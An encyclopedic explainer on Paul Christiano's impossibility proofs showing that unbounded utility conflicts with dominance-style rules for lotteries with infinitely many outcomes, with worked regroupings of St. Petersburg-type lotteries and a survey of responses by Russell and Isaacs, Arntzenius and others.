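# Christiano's impossibility results for unbounded utility functions

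## Lotteries, unbounded utility and the St. Petersburg game

Christiano's impossibility results are proofs in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose without knowing how things will turn out. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, published them in two posts on the forum LessWrong in February 2022. He proved that if an agent thinks outcomes can get better without limit, its preferences conflict with some modest-looking rules for comparing risky options when an option can have infinitely many possible results. Someone who accepts the proofs can drop the rules, hold that value has an upper limit, or refuse to rank such options, and each response has defenders.

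The proofs use hardly any mathematics beyond fractions. What they do need is a few exact definitions and one very old gambling puzzle.

### Lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a complete way things could turn out, with no uncertainty left. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and the probabilities sum to 1. Taking a job is a lottery in this sense. A single outcome also counts as a lottery, one that gives that outcome probability 1. A lottery can have infinitely many outcomes, because the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on also sum to 1.

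A mixture is a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries. Suppose ticket L gives an even chance of tea or coffee, while ticket M gives coffee with probability 1/4 and water with probability 3/4. A coin toss decides which ticket you get. The chance of tea is then 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the chance of coffee is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8, and the chance of water is the remaining 3/8. Decision theorists normally treat the two-stage lottery and the resulting one-stage lottery as the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) briefly mentions this as a technical assumption behind the standard theory.

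Christiano's proofs depend on this reduction because it also works in reverse, so a simple lottery can be rewritten as a compound one. The drinks lottery above is also a 1/4 chance of tea and a 3/4 chance of a coin flip between coffee and water. An agent with preferences over lotteries cannot prefer one of these descriptions to the other, since both describe the same lottery. Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes can be regrouped in the same way, and the problems arise in that case.

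A preference relation describes how an agent ranks lotteries. Weak preference, written A ≤ B, means that the agent regards B as at least as good as A. Strict preference, written A < B, means that A ≤ B holds but B ≤ A does not. If A ≤ B and B ≤ A both hold, the agent is indifferent between A and B.

Decision theorists usually ask that the relation be complete, so that any two lotteries are comparable, and transitive, so that A ≤ B and B ≤ C imply A ≤ C. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone who will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to swap C for A ends up poorer and holding what they started with. Completeness is more doubtful, because it is not obvious that an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, to use the encyclopedia's example.

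Christiano's first proof assumes neither property, only what he calls antisymmetry, which means that the agent never has both A < B and B < A. (Mathematicians more often call this "asymmetry" for a strict relation, and it follows at once if one defines strict preference from weak preference as above.) So pointing out that some lotteries are hard to compare is not enough to avoid that proof's conclusion.

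### What "more than twice as good" means

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. Modern decision theory mostly derives these numbers from the agent's preferences. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as holiday destinations, and are offered a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. The probability of Cardiff is adjusted until you are indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, so it is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1.

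This is also the lottery's expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that the procedure works for any finite set of outcomes. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and also satisfy independence and continuity, the agent maximises expected utility under some assignment of utilities. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into both options, with the same probability, does not reverse a preference between them. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

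The scale that comes out of this has no natural zero and no natural unit. Amsterdam could just as well be 1 and Cardiff 5, in which case Bangkok is 4. "Twice as good" therefore means nothing until one fixes a baseline, and Christiano's definition in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the earlier of the two posts, includes one. Let X₀ be the baseline outcome and let X₁ be something better. Then X₂ is more than twice as good as X₁ if

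X₁ < ½X₂ + ½X₀,

that is, if you would rather have a half chance of X₂, with X₀ otherwise, than have X₁ for certain. For an expected utility maximiser with X₀ at zero this comes to saying that X₂ has more than double the utility of X₁. But the condition itself mentions only a preference between two lotteries, and it makes sense for an agent who has no utility function at all.

In the proofs, unbounded utility means that there is an endless sequence of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, where X₁ is better than X₀ and each outcome is worse than a lottery with a half chance of the next outcome and a half chance of X₀. The subscripts are only a rough guide to how good each outcome is.

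Someone who values worlds in proportion to the number of happy lives in them has preferences like this. Let the baseline be an empty world. For any world with n happy lives, a world with 2n + 1 is more than twice as good, because a half chance of it, with the empty world otherwise, is worth n + ½ lives. So there is no best world and no upper limit on value, although each world in the series contains finitely many lives and has a finite value.

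Infinite utility differs from unbounded utility. Any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, would be better than any ordinary good, which violates continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* illustrates this with cheques for $1 and $2 and a prize of infinite utility. No gamble between the $1 and the infinite prize is exactly as good as the $2, because the gamble is better with any chance of the infinite prize and worse with none. The happy-lives example has no such prize. A one-in-a-million chance of a thousand happy lives is worth a thousandth of a life, so a single life for certain is better. Unbounded utility does imply that a one-in-a-million chance of a larger world, with more than a million happy lives, is better than the single life. A large enough prize exists for any nonzero probability, but the size needed grows without limit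 as the probability shrinks.

A utility function can be bounded even if more is always better. Suppose we value a world of n happy lives at n divided by (n + 1 billion). Each extra life adds value, but a world of a billion lives has a value of 1/2 and no world reaches 1, so no world is more than twice as good as that one. Christiano's proofs do not apply to this function because it is bounded.

If the person who counts happy lives also counts miserable ones as negative, in proportion to their number, then utility is unbounded in both directions. Any good world can be outweighed at even odds by a bad enough one, and any bad world by a good enough one. Christiano calls this symmetric unbounded utility, and he shows that it conflicts with an even weaker rule than one-directional unbounded utility does.

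### The St. Petersburg lottery

Toss a fair coin until it comes up heads. If that happens on the first toss, the prize is 2 units of utility; on the second, 4; on the third, 8; and so on, doubling each time. The expected utility is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which exceeds every finite number. Each prize is finite all the same, and most of them are out of reach in practice: the player has a three-in-four chance of winning 4 units or less. In terms of happy lives, this is a lottery over worlds of 2, 4, 8 and more lives. It requires no world with infinitely many.

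*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) derives the same oddity without adding up the infinite series, so the oddity does not come from doing arithmetic with a sum that has no finite value. The argument uses a shortened game that stops after n tosses and pays nothing if heads has not appeared by then. This game has finitely many outcomes, so its expected utility is an ordinary sum of n ones, and it is worth exactly n. Suppose the full game is played on the same coin. If heads comes up within n tosses, the two games pay the same. If heads comes later, the full game pays something and the shortened one pays nothing. The full game is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so it must be worth more than n. Since this holds for every n, the full game is worth more than any finite amount.

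The argument assumes that the agent values finite lotteries at their expected utility, and that it prefers one option to another if the first is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. The second assumption is a very mild dominance rule, though here it applies to a lottery with infinitely many outcomes.

The lottery is therefore better than each of its own prizes. For example, the player wins 16 if heads first appears on the fourth toss. The game that stops after sixteen tosses is worth exactly 16, and the full game is better than that one. The same is true of 1,024 or any other prize, so every player is certain to win something they consider worse than the ticket they had. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this absurd for a bettor who values wagers only as means to winning something.

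An infinitely good prize, if one existed, would be better than the lottery, because the lottery is sure to pay only a finite amount. The lottery is therefore better than every finite outcome and worse than every infinite one, so no outcome is exactly as good as the lottery.

The puzzle was originally about money. Nicolaus Bernoulli put it to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in a letter of September 1713. His version used a die, rolled until a six appears, instead of a coin. Montmort replied that such problems were not difficult, but he did not work out the sum for the expected winnings, which diverges. Gabriel Cramer simplified the game to coin tosses in 1728. Ten years later Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, discussed it in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name. Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli gave much the same answer, that a rich man gets less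 out of an extra coin than a poor man does, so one should average the usefulness of the winnings rather than the winnings themselves. One of Cramer's suggestions was that usefulness grows as the square root of money, which makes the game with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on worth slightly less than three coins. Bernoulli proposed the logarithm, which grows more slowly still.

This resolves the game for those particular prizes but does little more. The economist and mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that one can raise the prizes so that utility doubles from each prize to the next. Menger (1979), in *The role of uncertainty in economics*, dated the essay's substantial completion to 1923. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives an example in which utility is the base-10 logarithm of the dollar prize. If the prizes are $100,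 $10,000, $100 million, $10 quadrillion and so on, squaring each time, their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which gives the original sum again.

The same construction works for any utility function without an upper limit, not only the logarithm. For each n, some outcome has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and that outcome can be the prize for a first heads on toss n. Each term then contributes at least 1 to the expected utility. The construction fails for a bounded function because the utilities of the prizes cannot keep doubling. Menger concluded that only bounded utility functions avoid the problem.

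Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, objects to Menger's claim that no normal person would stake a fortune on the modified game. Menger set the prizes in proportion to the player's existing wealth, and so generously that someone who stakes nearly everything and gets the worst result, heads on the first toss, still ends up with more than six times what they began with. Peters is right, since plenty of normal people would take that bet, and this weakens Menger's appeal to what people would actually pay. The objection has less force against the version Christiano's argument needs, where the prizes are in utility, because there is no wealth to compare the ticket price with and the only question is how the lottery ranks against other lotteries.

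### The two posts

The St. Petersburg lottery is strange, but it does not by itself produce a contradiction, because an agent could consistently consider the lottery better than any of its possible outcomes. In his first post, published on 2 February 2022, Christiano adds a rule about mixtures and uses it to derive a contradiction. He addresses people who "think that they have unbounded utility functions", a view he describes as not necessarily crazy. He thinks the most appealing option for someone determined to keep symmetric unbounded utility is to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty.

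Christiano assumed that philosophers already knew the result, but he couldn't find it in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the St. Petersburg paradox. He wrote it up partly to have something simple to link to. A follow-up on 9 February gave slightly stronger arguments.

In a note added to *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano says that his argument is extremely similar to one by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. They start from recklessness, the willingness to give up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough finite one, and use transitivity to reach a contradiction. Christiano starts by denying timidity. A timid agent sometimes refuses any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. His argument also breaks a dominance rule that he finds more surprising to break than theirs, though he admits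 that by this stage the comparison is close to "splitting hairs".

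## What Christiano proved

The two posts contain five impossibility theorems, all proved the same way. Christiano takes a lottery with infinitely many outcomes, writes it as a mixture in more than one way, and applies a rule about mixtures to the different descriptions. The resulting preferences cannot all hold.

### A lottery better than itself

The shortest proof comes from *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* and has three premises. Two are already familiar: antisymmetry (never both A < B and B < A) and unbounded utilities, the endless chain of comparisons

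X₀ < 1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₁

X₁ < 1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₂

X₂ < 1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₄

and so on. The top line does the work of the plainer X₀ < X₁. Christiano chose the longer wording because deriving it from the plainer one would take an extra rule about mixing X₀ into both sides of a preference.

The remaining premise is dominance. Take two lists of lotteries, A₁, A₂, … and B₁, B₂, …, and a list of probabilities p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1. If Aᵢ < Bᵢ for every i, then

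p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … < p₁B₁ + p₂B₂ + …

If you improve every prize in a mixture and leave the probabilities alone, you improve the mixture. When there are finitely many prizes and each has a finite expected utility, anyone who maximises expected utility obeys this rule. Christiano also applies it to mixtures of infinitely many prizes.

Now consider the lottery

L = 1/2 X₀ + 1/4 X₁ + 1/8 X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

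Split the 1/2 chance of X₀ into pieces of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which together make up 1/2 again. Then join one piece to each of the other outcomes: the 1/4 piece to X₁, the 1/8 piece to X₂, and so on down the list. This gives a second description of L:

L = 1/2 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₁) + 1/4 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₂) + 1/8 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₄) + …

Both descriptions have the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, so we can compare them prize by prize. The table does this, with numbers of happy lives (0, 1, 3, 7, 15, …) as example outcomes that fit the chain.

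| Probability | Prize in the original list | Prize after regrouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X₀ (worth 0) | 1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₁ (worth 1/2) |
| 1/4 | X₁ (worth 1) | 1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₂ (worth 1 1/2) |
| 1/8 | X₂ (worth 3) | 1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₄ (worth 3 1/2) |
| 1/16 | X₄ (worth 7) | 1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₈ (worth 7 1/2) |

The chain of comparisons guarantees that the regrouped prize is better in every one of the infinitely many rows. By dominance, the regrouped mixture is better than the original one. But both mixtures are L, so L < L, which contradicts antisymmetry when A and B are both L.

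The proof does not need the factor of two. Christiano remarks that "at least 0.00001% better" would also work, because small percentages compound and the outcomes still improve without limit. Suppose that for some fixed probability p, which may be very close to 1, each outcome in the series is worse than a lottery that gives the next outcome with probability p and X₀ otherwise. Then the same regrouping shows that the lottery giving X₀ with probability 1 − p, the next outcome with probability p(1 − p), the one after that with probability p²(1 − p), and so on, is better than itself.

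The contradiction depends on the chain. It does not follow from a looser definition, on which utility is unbounded if for every n there is some outcome so good that a 1/n chance of it, with X₀ otherwise, is better than X₁. Christiano gives a counterexample with three outcomes, X₀, X₁ and a supreme outcome X∞. The agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance of X∞, and breaks ties by the chance of X₁. Any chance of X∞ is then better than X₁, so these preferences meet the looser definition, but they also satisfy antisymmetry and dominance. They contain no contradiction because this agent's utility is infinite rather than unbounded, and the chain stops at X∞ since nothing is twice as good.

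### With a weaker dominance rule

Someone might reply that two infinitely good lotteries are simply equal, so improving every prize need not make such a lottery strictly better. In his second post Christiano therefore asks for less. His new rule, weak lottery-lottery dominance, is that if Aᵢ ≤ Bᵢ for every i, then

p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … ≤ p₁B₁ + p₂B₂ + …

With this rule the argument above shows only that L ≤ L, which is true of any lottery. To get a contradiction he needs two further premises besides unbounded utilities (which now includes X₀ < X₁). The first is transitivity. The second is intermediate mixtures: if A < B and p is strictly between 0 and 1, then

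A < pA + (1 − p)B < B.

That is, a gamble between A and something better is better than A but worse than getting the better thing for certain.

He also needs a different lottery, in which the probabilities fall by a third at each step instead of by half:

K = 1/3 X₀ + 2/9 X₁ + 4/27 X₂ + 8/81 X₄ + 16/243 X₈ + …

First replace X₁ by X₀, which is worse. By weak dominance the result is no better than K. The chance of X₀ is now 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, so

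K ≥ 5/9 X₀ + 4/27 X₂ + 8/81 X₄ + 16/243 X₈ + …

Next, pair each of the other outcomes with an equal chance of X₀. The 4/27 chance of X₂ and a 4/27 chance of X₀ together make an 8/27 chance of the lottery 1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₂, and that lottery is better than X₁. In the same way X₄ and its share of X₀ make a 16/81 chance of something better than X₂. The pairs use up 4/27 + 8/81 + 16/243 + … = 4/9 of the probability of X₀, which leaves 1/9. Now swap every pair for the outcome it is better than. By weak dominance and transitivity,

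K ≥ M, where M = 1/9 X₀ + 8/27 X₁ + 16/81 X₂ + 32/243 X₄ + …

But M looks like the better lottery. It gives X₁, X₂, X₄ and every later outcome a probability one third higher than K does, and it gives the baseline X₀ a probability of 1/9 instead of 1/3. In fact K is just M watered down with the baseline:

K = 1/4 X₀ + 3/4 M.

You can check this term by term. The chance of X₀ is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3, the chance of X₁ is 3/4 × 8/27 = 2/9, and so on. So if M is better than X₀, intermediate mixtures implies that K is worse than M, which contradicts K ≥ M.

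Showing that M is better than X₀ takes a separate step. Christiano says it should feel obvious, and gives some further arithmetic for it. A shorter proof works if the agent can compare the outcomes in the series with one another. X₂ must then be better than X₁. Otherwise a half chance of X₂ would be no better than a half chance of X₁, which is worse than X₁ for certain, and this would contradict the chain of comparisons. The same reasoning shows that X₄ is better than X₂, and so on up the series. M is a 1/9 chance of X₀ and an 8/9 chance of a lottery whose prizes are all at least as good as X₁. By weak dominance, that lottery is at least as good as X₁, so it is better than X₀. By intermediate mixtures, M is then better than X₀ too.

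The slower fall in the probabilities is essential. If you apply the same steps to L, replacing X₁ with X₀ and then pairing, you get L back, which proves nothing. In K, the large outcomes have enough probability to more than make up for the loss of X₁. This is what Christiano means when he calls K "more infinite" than the usual St. Petersburg lottery.

He also gives an informal version of the argument. You hold a ticket for the St. Petersburg game, and somebody offers to swap it for a 50% chance of a fresh ticket. You may look at your winnings before you decide. Your winnings are finite, and a 50% chance of a fresh ticket is better than any finite amount, so you would swap no matter what you saw. It seems that you might as well swap without looking, but then a 50% chance of a ticket is at least as good as a ticket. The same reasoning works for a one-in-a-million chance.

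Intermediate mixtures rules this out, and the proof needs that premise. Without it, an agent could be indifferent between all lotteries with infinite expected utility and still satisfy all the other premises. Christiano expects some readers to find intermediate mixtures more controversial than the dominance rule, since many theories hold that a small chance of something infinitely good is as good as a certainty of it. He rejects such theories out of hand. The proof uses the principle only at probabilities of 3/4 and 8/9, not at tiny ones.

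### Good and bad outcomes together

If outcomes can also get worse without limit, a contradiction follows without intermediate mixtures, and from a dominance rule that only ever compares a lottery with a single outcome. This rule is weak outcome-lottery dominance. Let X be an outcome. If Aᵢ ≥ X for every i, then

p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … ≥ X,

and likewise with ≤ in place of ≥. So a mixture of lotteries that are all at least as good as a day at the beach must itself be at least as good as a day at the beach.

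The other premises are transitivity and symmetric unbounded utilities. The latter requires a pair of outcomes X₀ < X₁, and it requires that good and bad can always offset each other at two-to-one odds. However much better than X some outcome X⁺ is, there is an outcome X⁻ at least twice as far from X on the bad side, in the sense that

2/3 X⁺ + 1/3 X⁻ ≤ X.

However bad X⁻ is, there is an X⁺ at least twice as far above X as X⁻ is below it, so 2/3 X⁻ + 1/3 X⁺ ≥ X.

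The premise requires more than the existence of arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad outcomes. A person might always minimise expected suffering and consider pleasure only to break ties. For them, pleasure and suffering may both be unlimited, but no amount of pleasure makes up for any extra suffering, so the premise fails.

Christiano builds a series of outcomes by applying the premise over and over, measuring the distance from X₀ and from X₁ in turn. The subscripts can now be read as utilities. X₁ is 1 above X₀, so the first bad outcome is X₋₂, which is 2 below X₀. That is 3 below X₁, so the next good outcome is 6 above X₁, at X₇. Then comes X₋₁₄, measured from X₀ again, and then X₃₁, which is 30 above X₁ because X₋₁₄ is 15 below it. (The proof needs only this one series. Christiano states the premise for all outcomes because that makes it clearer why anyone would believe it.) The lottery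 is

S = 1/2 X₁ + 1/4 X₋₂ + 1/8 X₇ + 1/16 X₋₁₄ + 1/32 X₃₁ + …

First pair the terms from the beginning:

S = 3/4 (2/3 X₁ + 1/3 X₋₂) + 3/16 (2/3 X₇ + 1/3 X₋₁₄) + …

The first bracket has utility 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0, and the second has utility 2/3 × 7 − 1/3 × 14 = 0. By construction, every bracket is at most as good as X₀, so weak outcome-lottery dominance implies S ≤ X₀.

Then leave the first term alone and pair the rest:

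S = 1/2 X₁ + 3/8 (2/3 X₋₂ + 1/3 X₇) + 3/32 (2/3 X₋₁₄ + 1/3 X₃₁) + …

Here the first bracket is worth −2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 7 = 1, and the second is worth −2/3 × 14 + 1/3 × 31 = 1. Every part of this mixture is at least as good as X₁, so S ≥ X₁. By transitivity X₀ ≥ X₁, which contradicts the assumption that X₁ is better than X₀.

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* contains an earlier version of this proof that uses the simpler series X₁, X₋₂, X₄, X₋₈ and so on, where each outcome more than outweighs the one before. Pairing the outcomes one way makes the lottery strictly worse than X₀, and pairing them the other way makes it strictly better, which violates antisymmetry without relying on transitivity. The dominance rule in that version is that if every part of a mixture is strictly better than X, so is the mixture. Christiano adds that an even weaker rule would be enough. Under that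 rule, if X₁ is better than X₀ and every lottery in a mixture is better than X₁, then the mixture is better than X₀.

He later added a theorem to the same post, because he had become more sympathetic to people who give up dominance and wanted a principle that would feel stranger to break. The principle is that if you are indifferent between X and each of several lotteries, you are also indifferent between X and any mixture of them. The other premises are transitivity, intermediate mixtures and a series of outcomes in which each exactly offsets the one before, with utilities 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on. Suppose a lottery gives these outcomes probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, so the weighted utilities are 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 + … If you pair the outcomes from the beginning, every pair is exactly as good as X₀, so the whole lottery is too. If you instead set the first outcome aside and pair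 the rest, each pair is again as good as X₀, so the lottery is an even chance of X₁ or something as good as X₀. By intermediate mixtures and transitivity, the lottery is then better than X₀, which is a contradiction.

### Is the regrouping legitimate?

That last series looks like a well-known piece of bad arithmetic. Grouping 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … seems to give 0, while grouping it as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … seems to give 1. The mistake is to move brackets around in a series that does not converge. One commenter on the first post made this objection, saying he knew of no safe way to rearrange an infinite series unless it converges.

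The proofs never add up such a series. In an expression like 1/2 X₀ + 1/4 X₁ + 1/8 X₂ + …, the symbols X₀, X₁ and X₂ stand for outcomes, and the expression lists the probability of each one. Only the probabilities are added, and because they are never negative and sum to 1, their total stays the same however the series is split or reordered. When the 1/2 chance of X₀ in L is split into 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, it is still a 1/2 chance of X₀. The two descriptions of L give every outcome the same probability, so they describe the same lottery. The arithmetic for S uses utilities only to check single pairs, each with two terms.

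The objection is partly right, because the expected utilities of these lotteries diverge or oscillate without settling, which could not happen with a bounded utility function. If utility is bounded, moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another changes a lottery's expected utility only slightly, so the value of an infinite mixture is the limit of what its finite parts contribute. If utility is unbounded, moving a one-in-a-million probability can change the expected utility by any amount, so the value of the mixture need not be that limit. This is a reason to doubt that a dominance rule that works for finite mixtures also holds for infinite ones, and many defenders of unbounded utility do doubt it, but it is no reason to think that regrouping changes the lottery.

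### What the proofs assume

None of the theorems assumes a numerical utility function, so it does not help to measure utility in a richer number system, such as the hyperreals, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. The proofs show that no preferences can satisfy the premises, whatever numbers the agent uses. Christiano thinks the hyperreals make matters harder if one also wants preferences over lotteries with hyperreal probabilities.

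The theorems also do not assume completeness. You cannot keep dominance by declaring L incomparable with everything, because dominance itself requires L to be better than L.

Christiano assumes that the agent has preferences over every lottery with countably many outcomes, meaning outcomes that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. He said in the comments that he assumes preferences over "totally arbitrary probability distributions over outcomes". Several readers replied that this is the assumption to drop.

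### Why the two-sided result is harder to escape

Someone whose utility is unbounded only upwards can keep weak dominance in a fairly natural way, by counting all lotteries with infinite expected utility as equally good and as better than everything finite. Improving the prizes of such a lottery then never makes it worse, so weak lottery-lottery dominance holds. Transitivity also holds, but they have to give up intermediate mixtures. Suppose they have a 1% chance of playing the St. Petersburg game and a 99% chance of a billion years of torture. If the torture is only finitely bad, they are indifferent to swapping the two probabilities.

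Counting all infinitely good lotteries as equal does not help with S, the lottery of alternating good and bad outcomes, because S is not infinitely good. The running total of its weighted utilities goes 1/2, 0, 7/8, 0, 31/32, 0 and so on, with the nonzero values approaching one. Giving up intermediate mixtures would not help either, since the proof about S does not use that assumption. Someone who accepts unbounded utility would have to give up transitivity or weak outcome-lottery dominance, or else refuse to have preferences over lotteries like S. Christiano thinks that almost anyone who accepts unbounded utility should accept it in both directions, and anyone who subtracts miserable lives from happy ones already does.

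## Keeping unbounded utility by giving up dominance

Although dominance for infinite mixtures looks like the easiest premise in these proofs to give up, Russell and Isaacs use a story to show that someone whose preferences violate it can end up wasting money.

### Lin's wasted trip

Each extra dollar is worth the same to Lin, however rich she gets. She owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. Someone in Long Beach has a ticket for another game with the same prizes, played with a different coin, and offers to swap tickets and pay her $100. The round trip costs $50. The two tickets seem equally good to Lin, so she expects to come out $50 ahead and sets off.

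She then checks her phone and sees that the other coin came up heads on the fourth toss, so the other ticket is worth only $16. Swapping would now get her $116 in return for a ticket she values above any finite sum. She therefore keeps her original ticket and has lost $50.

Lin would have turned down the other ticket whatever its prize, even if the first heads had come on the fortieth toss and made it worth over a trillion dollars. She was going to go home regardless of what her phone showed, so staying home from the start was certain to leave her $50 better off.

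If Lin foresaw this, she would not make the trip, but Russell and Isaacs have a version for that case too. This time the owner of the other ticket is coming to visit. He will tell Lin what her ticket has won, then let her swap it for his if she pays $100. She can cancel the visit for $50. Lin knows that once she hears her result she will pay the $100, because she prefers an unplayed ticket to any finite prize. Before she hears it, though, she thinks paying $100 to swap one unplayed ticket for another is worse than losing $50. So she pays $50 to avoid finding out what she has won, even though she could have let him come, refused the swap and kept her money.

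She might instead choose a plan at the start and stick to it even when it later looks bad. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, since decision theory would then guide her in only one special decision.

### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

According to them, Lin's preferences before she learns something don't fit with her preferences afterwards. She violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which applies when the possibilities are divided into countably many cases, each with a nonzero probability. If B is at least as good as A given each case, then B is at least as good as A now. If B is also strictly better given at least one of the cases, then B is strictly better now.

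If we divide the possibilities by what Lin's own ticket wins, in every case she prefers the other ticket, which is still unplayed, so the principle requires her to prefer it now. But if we divide them by what the other ticket wins, the principle requires her to prefer her own, and she can't prefer each ticket to the other.

With finitely many cases, this is the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, one of the foundations of expected utility theory. Translated from cases into mixtures, the countable version includes both of Christiano's rules for comparing two mixtures part by part. It also leads to a contradiction faster than his proofs do. The St. Petersburg lottery is a mixture of its prizes, and it is also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself with the same probabilities. Each copy is better than the matching prize, so the countable version implies that the lottery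 is better than itself. When a commenter pointed Christiano to the paper, he replied that it seemed better than his own post.

Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting Savage's principle support the countable version equally well. People who break the finite principle can also end up with a plan that is certain to do worse than another they could have chosen. They can foresee regretting a choice, they will sometimes pay to avoid information, and they may even refuse the advice of a friend who shares their values and knows strictly more. Lin's case differs only in that she learns the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers. Such questions are ordinary; for example, before you look out of the window, you don't have a finite list of what you might see.

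### Is Lin irrational?

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that an agent can suffer losses like Lin's without making any mistake. One of their examples is a game with two lottery tickets, A and B. Whatever A is worth, there is a 3/7 chance that B is worth twice as much and a 4/7 chance that it is worth half as much, so on average B is worth 8/7 of A. The same holds with A and B exchanged. (The one exception is that if either ticket is worth $1, the lowest value, the other is worth $2.)

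You learn what A is worth, and you can pay one cent to have B minus A added to your bank account. Then someone erases your memory of A's value, tells you B's, and offers to add A minus B for another cent. Each payment has a positive expected gain, but if you make both, the two differences cancel and you have lost two cents.

Arntzenius and colleagues see nothing wrong with either decision. By the second round the player can't undo the first payment, and paying again is the better bet. A player who could make a binding commitment beforehand would commit to paying neither time. One who can't will lose money, but Arntzenius and colleagues blame "their inability to self bind" rather than their reasoning. They also imagine the game played by two friends in separate rooms who share their winnings. One friend learns A's value, the other learns B's, both pay, and together they lose two cents. It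 would be odd to call either friend irrational, and a single player's earlier and later selves are in much the same position.

Russell and Isaacs answer that this defence applies equally to finite cases. If my self today and my self tomorrow are like two players, each responsible only for their own move, then someone who loses money by breaking the finite principle has the same excuse. Defending Lin this way therefore means giving up one of the main arguments for Savage's principle. Russell and Isaacs also cite a later paper in which Arntzenius himself argues that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions.

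*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* gives a second argument, which does depend on infinity. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden. Each further piece is worth having whatever else she takes, yet taking all of them is a disaster. Taking any finite number of pieces is worse than taking one more, so every acceptable choice has a better alternative, and we can hardly blame Eve for making a choice that another one beats. But Lin had only three plans: stay at home, go and swap, or go and keep her ticket. Neither of the other two was certain to beat staying at home.

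Russell and Isaacs have the stronger argument in this exchange, but their conclusion applies only to people who accept the finite principle for the reasons Russell and Isaacs list. Others accept it because maximising expected utility does well over a long run of bets, and Russell and Isaacs admit that this argument does not extend straightforwardly to infinite cases.

Russell and Isaacs also have doubts of their own. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if it offered enough extra years. Russell and Isaacs agree that this seems perfectly reasonable, although it makes his utility unbounded and exposes him to the same losses as Lin. They find such trades even more compelling when the stakes are large numbers of people saved from harm, and they write that they are "not sure what to think."

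### Restricting the rule

One commenter on Christiano's second post was unimpressed by contradictions that involve the St. Petersburg lottery, because many theories give outlandish results there. The commenter argued that decision theorists developed their rules for finite or otherwise well-behaved cases and may have to adjust them for stranger ones. Perhaps the sure-thing principle should not apply to a lottery that is better than each of its possible results.

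Christiano replied that his premises are inconsistent, which is worse than having strange consequences. He thought that if a mixture of lotteries, each strictly better than X, can fail to be even as good as X, then the numbers an agent assigns to its options are not utilities in the decision-theoretic sense, and we should stop calling what it does "expected utility maximization". He allowed that a theory might still look like maximising an unbounded utility function in a limited range of situations, but doubted that we can set the difficult cases aside. He had tried to work out how valuable it is to speed up technological progress, using a utility proportional to population, and couldn't get coherent answers.

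The disagreement is partly about terminology, since a defender of unbounded utility can say that they maximise expected utility wherever it is well defined and need some other rule elsewhere. But the commenter's restriction is too narrow for someone whose utility is unbounded in both directions. S, the lottery of alternating good and bad outcomes, has outcomes far above and far below any value we could sensibly give it. Because S is not better than all of its outcomes, the restricted dominance rule still applies to it, and the contradiction remains. To avoid the contradiction, the restriction has to cover every lottery whose expected utility does not add up to a definite finite number. Dominance then no longer applies to the lotteries in dispute, and nothing stops someone from preferring a 50% chance of a St. Petersburg ticket to the ticket itself.

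Stochastic dominance can fill part of this gap. By this rule, A is better than B if A is at least as likely as B to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. A St. Petersburg ticket is better than a 50% chance of one, because it is twice as likely to reach any given prize. Regrouping a lottery doesn't change these chances, so no lottery can be better than itself. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes stochastic dominance as a general theory of rational choice.

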